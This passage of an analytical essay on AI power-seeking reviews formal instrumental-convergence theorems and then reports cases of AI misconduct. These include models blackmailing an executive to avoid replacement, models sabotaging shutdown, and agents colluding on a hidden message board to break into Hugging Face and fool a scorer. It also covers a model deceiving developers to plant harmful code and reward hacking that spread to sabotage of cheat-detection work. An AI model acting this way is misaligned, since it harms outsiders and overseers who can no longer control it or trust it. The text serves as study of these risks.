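With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An optimal policy gives the highest expected discounted total.

Impatience can change the count. Suppose the agent has to enter the room through A. In the third row of the table, shutdown is worth 2, A is worth 1 and B is worth 3. Shutdown gives the agent a weighted average of 2 per step. The room gives it 1 on the first step and 3 from then on, which averages (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 3 = 1 + 2γ. The room is better only if γ is more than 0.5. A less patient agent would choose shutdown in this row too, so it would choose shutdown in three rows and the room in three.

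### The formal definition of power

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure this by asking how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D, which represents our beliefs about the agent's goal. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

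Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. An agent in shutdown gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With three places to choose from, the average would be 3/4. Turner and colleagues also consider a room where the agent can stay in one place but can visit the other only every second step. For a very patient agent, this room has a power of 7/12, more than shutdown but less than the room with free movement.

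These figures depend on D. If we were certain that the agent got a reward only in shutdown, shutdown would offer the most power, because it would be the best place from which to achieve the only goal the agent could have. So to claim that the room offers more power, we need a way to compare different beliefs about the goal.

### More options, more power

Turner and colleagues compare them by rearranging the rewards among the states, as the table does, and counting how many rearrangements favour each side. In their sense, a claim holds "for most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

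The first theorem is that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most reward functions. In the theorem's exact sense, the room has more options than shutdown because it contains a copy of shutdown and also has B. If we swap the names of shutdown and A, "stay in shutdown for ever" becomes "stay in A for ever", which an agent in the room can do.

The same swap explains the proof. Shutdown is best in the last two rows of the table. Swapping the values of shutdown and A turns the fifth row into the second and the sixth into the fourth, and A is best in both of these. Every assignment where shutdown is best therefore has a partner where the room is better, so shutdown can't be better in more assignments than the room. The first and third rows are also partners, but a patient agent prefers the room in both, so it prefers the room in four rows and shutdown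 in two.

The second theorem compares two actions. Suppose the first leads to a region that contains a copy of the region the second leads to, and the agent can reach each region only by taking the corresponding action. Then the first action, which keeps more options open, is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second.

Few environments have symmetries as exact as these theorems require, so Turner and colleagues add a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1). If such an agent could settle in several different states, it will tend not to settle in any particular one, including shutdown. If there are 1,000 such states, each with a different value, shutdown is best in only one of every thousand ways to assign those values. They apply this result to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when the player will die by going left. Going left leads to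 one "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

The definition does not automatically make power-seeking optimal, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. One path leads to a position from which the agent can settle in any of three states, and another to a position from which it can settle in only two of them. With random rewards, the first position has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. The second path is still optimal two-thirds of the time, because the first is a detour whenever the best state is one of the two that both paths can reach.

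The theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly in finite environments they can observe completely. Real tasks seldom take place in such environments, and trained systems rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, does not require the decision-maker to choose perfectly. It covers any decision-maker that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If most outcomes require power, most settings will direct it towards those outcomes.

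According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory predicts that a trained policy will seek power to the extent that it optimises the reward function used to train it. The CoinRun agent's policy did not optimise its training reward once the coin had been moved.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

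Thorstad thinks this missing step is the one that matters. He distinguishes three claims, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest, that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems mainly support a different claim, that an agent would avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already taking over, but it does not show that an AI would try to take over.

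Gaining power, as formally defined, also doesn't necessarily harm anyone. An agent gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are. For example, an AI that wants to save whales can gain power without taking anything from anyone, by learning more about whales.

An agent that wanted power over people might still want something else more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but do not always destroy their competitors, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

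### Why a count of values may mislead

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this does not show that he was close to being one.

Suppose Thorstad could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. The four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these give a crime the highest value. The share of assignments that favor crime has risen, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one, because his values were not assigned at random.

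A defender can reply that the rearrangements stand for AI systems that developers might have built by accident if they had trained them a little differently. That would make the count relevant only if training could easily have produced those other values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, although developers will usually try to choose a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

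Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that even an imperfectly trained superintelligence could learn that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But as Dung argues, it could learn this without caring about it.

### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely among these states but never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

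Suppose that Dreamland has nine states and the room still has two. If we assign eleven different values at random, each state is equally likely to get the highest, so the best state is in Dreamland in 9 of 11 cases, or about 82%. The agent therefore prefers the room only about 18% of the time, down from two-thirds in the original problem. By the same reasoning that led us to predict it would avoid shutdown, we should now predict that it will choose Dreamland.

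Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They could accept the prediction, which would mean there is an easy way to make a dangerous agent harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. If it gives all nine a single value, there are only three values again, and the room wins four times in six. But then the prediction depends on how finely someone chose to divide the harmless outcomes, and we learn little about the agent from the number of states.

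The second answer seems right for an agent that wants paperclips. Dreamland contains none, so a paperclip maximiser would probably find it no better than shutdown and would still have a reason to avoid both. But this conclusion, like Omohundro's about the chess robot, comes from knowing that the agent wants something in the outside world, not from counting.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw, and asks what Sia would probably do if it were perfectly rational. A number represents how much Sia desires each way the world might turn out. Before learning anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy it equally well on average, and think it as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Learning how much Sia likes one world also tells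 us nothing about how much it likes another. (Dreamland shows how strong this last assumption is, because an agent that enjoyed counting white sheep would probably enjoy counting black ones.)

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, even if one is to exterminate humanity and the other is to take up gardening. With three or more options, however, some can be more likely than others to rank first. Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

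One bias is towards options that leave less to chance, if Sia's random desires follow a bell curve. A plan with only one possible result may be wonderful or terrible by Sia's standards, whereas a plan with many possible results averages the good ones with the bad. The plan with one result is therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

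Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, at least in some simple decisions. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and then be certain to take the first prize. Sia judges the possible futures by its present desires. If it also cares about whether those desires change, it is comparing one possible future with the better of two. By the same count as before, keeping its desires is the better choice in two cases out of three.

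The remaining bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can either take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine other prizes on later days. Today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best, so Sia will probably wait.

This last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with playing safe, because each survival creates further choices. If Sia picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe, other things being equal.

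Similarly, killing people might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but it might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents create situations in which Sia has something to decide. Gallow adds that a bias can make an outcome more likely while leaving it improbable. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

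A critic in the discussion of Gallow's draft objected that comparing plans in pairs misses the point of instrumental convergence. Suppose there are ten plans, each equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with building better tools. Sia will then begin by building better tools nine times out of ten, even though no single plan is favored over another. Gallow had acknowledged in the same discussion that plans for gaining power may be more numerous. But he thought they might also leave more to chance, which would count against them, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

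This objection limits what we can conclude from Gallow's pairwise result, but it is not enough to support the prediction of catastrophe. Someone would still have to show that most of the best plans begin by taking power from people rather than merely building tools.

### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney tries to state what is right about instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues needed. His agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, and care only about the final outcome rather than collecting rewards at every step.

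A lottery, in Tarsney's sense, assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent in a given position can choose among certain lotteries by planning its later choices in different ways. If L(t) is the set of lotteries available from position t, then t gives an agent more power than position u if

L(u) ⊂ L(t),

which means that t offers every lottery that u offers and at least one more.

Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose, meaning an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping two outcomes' utilities never makes an assignment more or less likely. It must also leave every range of utilities possible and be practically certain to give the agent some preference, since an agent that valued every outcome equally would have no goal.

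Suppose that position u leads only to outcome X, while position t lets the agent choose between X and Y. If the agent prefers Y, it will choose t. If it prefers X, the positions are equally good and it picks one at random with equal probability. If the two preferences are equally likely, and ignoring exact ties between X and Y, it will choose t in 75% of cases.

Tarsney defines four kinds of advantage in power and proves how reliably random agents would choose the more powerful position.

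| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| An expansion of the other's lotteries in every direction | Is practically certain to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, after renaming outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| An expansion in every direction, after renaming outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose it |

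An expansion "in every direction" means, roughly, that the agent can do at least slightly better whatever its goal is. Money, energy or computing power might come close to providing this. An agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get such an expansion.

Survival fits the first row. A destroyed agent can do nothing, but a surviving agent could usually get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so it has at least as many options. Tarsney recognises that this is an idealisation. In practice, most actions open some options and close others, and then neither of the positions being compared has to be more powerful in any of his four senses.

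### Two positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents choose. His counterexample is easy to follow with ten outcomes.

In the veto position, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. In the boost position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves each of the other nine with 1/12.

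An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 0 to one dreadful outcome and 1 to every other outcome. Its expected utility is 1 in the veto position, because it can rule out the dreadful outcome, but only 11/12 in the boost position. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one marvellous outcome and 0 to every other outcome. Its expected utility is 1/9 in the veto position and 1/4 in the boost position.

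The easy-to-please agent therefore chooses the veto, and the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost. To predict what a random agent will do, we need to know which type is more common, but Tarsney's assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of either. So any definition that ranked one position above the other would give the wrong prediction for some population, even though the utilities were drawn without favouring particular outcomes.

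This difficulty becomes less important as an agent approaches absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, both agents can get a utility of 1, the most any position could give them. An agent that can bring about any outcome with a probability of 0.99 does nearly as well. If its favourite outcome is worth 1, its expected utility is at least 0.99.

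How much an agent would risk for nearly absolute power depends on how good its present prospects are. Suppose that failure is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.6 would accept almost a 40% chance of failure, while one whose prospects are worth 0.98 would accept only about a 1% chance. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of overwhelming power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and must give something up to seek more power.

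Tarsney does not claim that such power would always come at other people's expense. He imagines some friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but would defer to anyone who suggested different ones. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. One agent's power is more likely to come at another's expense when they want different things and refuse to give way. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that developers will find it hard to give them good ones.

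### Goals without hostility

None of these results depends on malice. The agent in the opening count has nobody to hate, and it avoids shutdown only when it values another state more. A few of Tarsney's random agents would want people to suffer, but under his assumptions, every agent that ranks human misery first and human happiness last is exactly as likely as one that ranks them the other way round, and both would gain from absolute power.

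The results do depend on an agent that chooses according to its goal. Turner and colleagues' original theorems assume the agent follows the best policy for a fixed reward function, and Gallow and Tarsney assume an agent that maximises expected utility. The work on retargetable decision-makers allows imperfect choices, but these must still follow the target that someone or something has set.

The theorems assume something like a will, in the sense of a stable goal that organises an agent's actions over time. They don't require the kind of conscious desire that Searle denied to computers. Someone who thinks an AI would need such a goal before it sought power can accept every theorem here. The theorems describe what follows from having such a goal, but they cannot establish whether training will produce systems that have one.

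## What AI systems have done without being told to do harm

### Pricing programs that stopped competing

Theorems cannot show what trained systems will do, so researchers have to build these systems and observe them. Some of the simplest ones are programs that set prices. Competition between two shops that sell similar goods usually keeps prices down, and in most countries the shops break the law if they agree not to compete on price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether pricing programs would charge high prices without any such agreement.

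Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The program received both firms' last prices, chose its firm's next price, and was rewarded with that firm's profit. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

In the main version, each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The economists measured how far the programs got from one to the other by

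Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is a firm's average profit, π_N is its profit under competition (about 0.22 per round), and π_M is its profit under monopoly (about 0.34). After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically settled at a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.8, each firm earns about 0.31 per round.

The economists then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats, and both prices rose back to roughly their old level over the next few rounds.

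In 2022, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that this result depends on how the programs learn. Programs that learned only from the prices they had actually charged reached high prices, but prices came much closer to the competitive level when the programs also estimated what other prices would have earned. The result may also be less likely in real markets, because few would give a program hundreds of thousands of rounds to practise.

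Some evidence that pricing software can raise prices comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models also reached high prices. Innocuous-looking changes to the instructions substantially affected how high those prices were.

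Of the grades of intent, indifference comes closest to describing how the Q-learning programs treated customers, whose losses were not part of the reward. The price cuts that punished a rival look more like a means to an end. But a table of past profits has a will only in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

### An assistant that blackmails

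Language models can also describe the harm they are about to do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email under instructions that gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness and did not mention blackmail. It learned from the emails that the company's strategy was moving away from that goal, that an executive was about to replace the model with another system, and that the executive was having an affair.

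| Model | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

Anthropic then varied the reasons for blackmail. No model attempted it when there was neither a conflict over goals nor a threat of replacement. This resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention. The models didn't threaten the executive when they had nothing to gain by it, so the blackmail fits the grade of intention, as a means. Nothing suggests malice. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical or risky and then attempted it anyway.

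In another condition, Anthropic told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goal, and many still frequently attempted blackmail. This is harder to explain, because a model whose only goal was American competitiveness would have had little reason to blackmail anyone when its successor would carry on the work. Bostrom makes this exception to his claim that agents will try to stay in operation. The models may have doubted that the successor would be as good, or they may have been pursuing something other than the goal in their instructions.

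The scenario was also extremely contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that putting the threat and the secret side by side may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. It had also left the models few other ways to protect their goal, and it had seen no such behaviour in real use. An employer therefore cannot use the 96% rate to estimate how likely an email assistant is to blackmail someone.

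Researchers found much less misconduct when they tested for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and confirmed no case in which a model did so.

### Models that kept the machine on

In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent received more reward if it disabled its off switch. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a similar choice. Each model worked through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it saw a notice that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100.

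Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which of their instructions took priority. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the two researchers reran the test with a prompt that gave accepting shutdown clear priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

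Palisade's fuller study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), answered part of this objection. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to interfere, and in some conditions a model did so in up to 97% of runs. But small changes to the prompt made large differences. Models resisted more if the prompt suggested that they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown if it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions.

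Nobody was harmed in these runs. The models that resisted did disable the shutdown deliberately, as a means of finishing the problems or staying on, but the study does not show which. It would be easy to put this down to an urge to survive that also explains the blackmail. If one urge explained both, o3 should have stood out in both tests, but it was among the worst at allowing shutdown and rarely attempted blackmail. (The comparison is only rough, since o3 had its own version of the blackmail scenario.)

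### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

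OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Because of an unintended flaw in the test's design, roughly 30–40% of the targets could not be beaten through the specified weakness.

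The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to contact one another. About 1,200 agents eventually shared an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face and reached several private database records and private code repositories.

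About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating "under reduced safeguards" and acting against the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

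The first reports suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. METR published a different explanation a month later. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents needed only four hours to develop a universal cheat for ExploitGym that gave them the flag for any task. They did not use it, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

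So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never installed the check they were trying to fool, so they could have got full marks just by handing in the flags.

METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and label the motives each agent expressed. Most expressed several.

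| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or access | 66 |
| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, and about 30 mainly at getting solutions or records. These numbers are uncertain because METR had no time to check the labels in detail, and because GPT-5.6 Sol, some of whose copies had taken part in the attack, did the reading. METR says it noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but might have missed them.

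The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% joined in. It also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

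Some agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another found that it could reboot or delete machines at Hugging Face and decided that this would be too great an ethical risk, although it kept exploring the company's systems. A third considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean deceiving someone outside the test, and the third agent obeyed.

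The agents broke in intentionally, to learn about the scorer. They recognized that entering the company's systems was wrong, but most of them gave this too little weight to change what they did. They did give harm some weight, since an agent that gave it none would not turn down the chance to delete a stranger's machines. In the village example, these agents would have a small positive λ, large enough to rule out some plans but too small to rule out the attack. Malice is a poor explanation for this behavior. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

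People had ordered these agents to hack, switched off filters that might have blocked them, and given many of them an impossible job. A defender of the directed-harm view could point to these facts, which make the case a poor guide to how the same models behave in an office. But the order was to attack a target that OpenAI had provided for the purpose. Some of the agents chose Hugging Face on their own, knowing it was outside their instructions.

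### An attack that nobody requested

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 28 September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

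Transformer, a publication on AI policy, explains that AISI modelled the test on that summer's incidents. Astra had a difficult cybersecurity task, and nobody asked it to attack anyone else. It still invented false identities to deceive the simulated developers of an open-source project into accepting harmful code. The deception was useful only for getting the task done, so this is again intention without malice.

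The two results can both be right, because the tests differ. Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident, warned readers not to be reassured when a particular kind of misbehaviour drops from a high rate to almost zero. He thinks such a drop is a sign that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" rather than correcting their causes. AISI's result is what one would expect if he is right. A less alarming possibility is that some of the difference between Astra and earlier models may come from ability, since a more skilled model would carry out more attacks even if it were no more willing to try.

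### Confusion about what was allowed

Some systems may have done harm because they misunderstood their situation. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its model Claude had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The outside company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed what it was told, it made a serious mistake without intending harm, like the system whose map did not show the village.

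AISI also had an incident that summer, when it compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. Some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the attacks did not surprise him at all, given this set-up. He attributes most of the reported cases to Claude Mythos 5. In one case, the model seems to have mistaken a real code repository for part of its task.

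Some of the tasks were also faulty, so agents believed they could not succeed in the intended way. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, AISI did not think this fully explained the agents' behavior, because they had also acted outside their authority.

To test whether confusion was causing models to resist shutdown, Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the instructions clear. The models they tested stopped resisting, so confusion is a good explanation of Palisade's first results. It explains the Hugging Face attack poorly, because METR looked for agents that thought the break-in was part of their task and found none. The agents knew what was permitted but were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

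### Playing a familiar part

Maarten Boudry and Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, explain much of this behaviour as role-play. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that fight to survive. When a model is told that it is an AI facing replacement and is shown a compromising secret, blackmail is the obvious way to continue the story. On this view, the experiment shows what people have written about AI but very little about what the model wants.

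This would explain why models in the blackmail tests still attempted blackmail when the replacement shared their goal, since the story is just as familiar in that case. It also fits Palisade's finding that models resisted more when they read that they would never run again.

One result in Anthropic's study seems to suggest that the model was not merely performing for the experimenters. In a version of the scenario that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If it had been performing, one might expect more blackmail when it thought nothing was at stake. But the experimenters did not control what the model concluded, so the comparison cannot show that the belief caused the blackmail. A model can write "this is real" as a line in the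 story, and perhaps it did so in the runs that read most like a thriller.

A better experiment would keep the incentives but remove the drama. The Hugging Face incident came closer to this than any of the laboratory scenarios, although nobody designed it as an experiment. The agents had a dry technical exercise with no villain, no secret and no threat to their existence, so if they were acting out a story about rebellious machines, the story did not come from the task. However, the situation soon became more dramatic on the message board. Agents that discovered it were ecstatic, began calling themselves a collective, and asked one another to accept "permadeath" for the group's sake. Role-play may help explain what the agents did together, but it does little to explain why agents working alone had already started to cheat.

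Even where the role-play explanation is correct, an email assistant that blackmails an executive because the plot seems to require it still harms him. But if a story has to set the behaviour off, it should be rare in ordinary work, where such stories seldom come up.

### Habits that training rewarded

A system may also have been rewarded for cheating in training and kept cheating afterwards, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to May and blamed poor alignment as well as poor security. Researchers also told METR that agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

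Habit would help to explain why many agents gave up their own chances to help others. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might show the group how the scorer worked. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, but these agents did the opposite. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be how they learned to do this.

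Agents that had seen a flag by improper means believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, which also suggests a more calculating explanation. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This does not explain every case, since other agents shared discoveries they knew would not help with their own task, and some described this as altruism.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

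The researchers then repeated the training with a line added to the prompt saying that this sort of cheating was acceptable. The model cheated as much as before, in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. So reward can create a habit of cheating, but whether the habit spreads to other misbehaviour seems to depend on whether the prompt allows the cheating. A model that is allowed to cheat may learn only how to pass the test, but if cheating breaks its instructions, it may also learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Habit and role-play are therefore hard to separate, because training may be teaching the model which role to play.

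### Reasoning from ends to means

Defenders of instrumental convergence would say that the systems did these things because they were useful. Parts of the Hugging Face record fit this explanation. One agent planned an experiment on the scorer, but called it off after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own task in more than 20%. Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent some of them to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs. When they found none, it seems to have dropped the attack, though METR notes that the record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample aimed to get equipment or access that might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts.

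Other parts of the episode seem less planned. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and joined hoping to find something interesting. Thorstad objected that a thing's usefulness is not enough to show that an agent will pursue it. Here, most agents on the board did pursue it, and harmed a real company, but they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Agents with solvable tasks may never have looked for the board. The finding that 90% joined the attack therefore applies only to a group that had already begun to break the rules.

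An experimenter could separate planning from habit by truthfully telling agents that they have already passed, while leaving them the same opportunities to cheat. Agents that cheat in order to pass should stop, while those that cheat out of habit should carry on for a while, as the CoinRun agent did. In the blackmail scenario, removing every reason for blackmail stopped it. This result favours planning over a fixed habit, although the change also removed the threat that made the scenario a good story.

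Finding out how an AI agent came to misbehave requires access to the developer's training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR's own six-day inquiry at OpenAI covered what the agents did and the reasons they gave. It examined none of those three questions, and the agreed terms left out how the agents had come to behave that way.

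## How competition replaces human work and what happens to wages

In the economic-pressure account, AI systems can cause harm by doing the same work as people for less money. They can do this while following their instructions, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which disobeyed theirs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms keep the books for the 200 shops in a town, and the shops always choose the cheaper firm. Serving a shop costs $50 a month, all of it in wages. Both firms charge $55, so each has 100 clients and makes a profit of $500 a month. Then a new AI system can do the same work for $20 a shop.

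If one firm replaces its staff and cuts its price to $45, it wins all 200 clients and earns 200 × $25 = $5,000. Its rival would have to charge $50 even to make no profit. Once the rival automates too, the price falls further. If competition again leaves each firm a margin of $5, each charges $25 and earns $500.

| A firm's monthly profit | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its staff | $500 | $0 |
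| It automates | $5,000 | $500 |

A firm earns more by automating, whether or not its rival does. A manager who is fond of the bookkeepers can delay dismissing them, but only until clients leave for a rival that has automated. The firm foresees the bookkeepers' hardship but doesn't intend it, since it would automate even if they all had better jobs to go to.

Both firms end up with the profit they started with. Of the $10,000 a month that used to go to wages, the shops now save $6,000 and the AI supplier receives $4,000. Andreessen answers worries about lost jobs by pointing out that the shops will spend savings like that $6,000 on something else. He is right, but that spending creates jobs for people only if people are still worth hiring to make whatever the shops buy.

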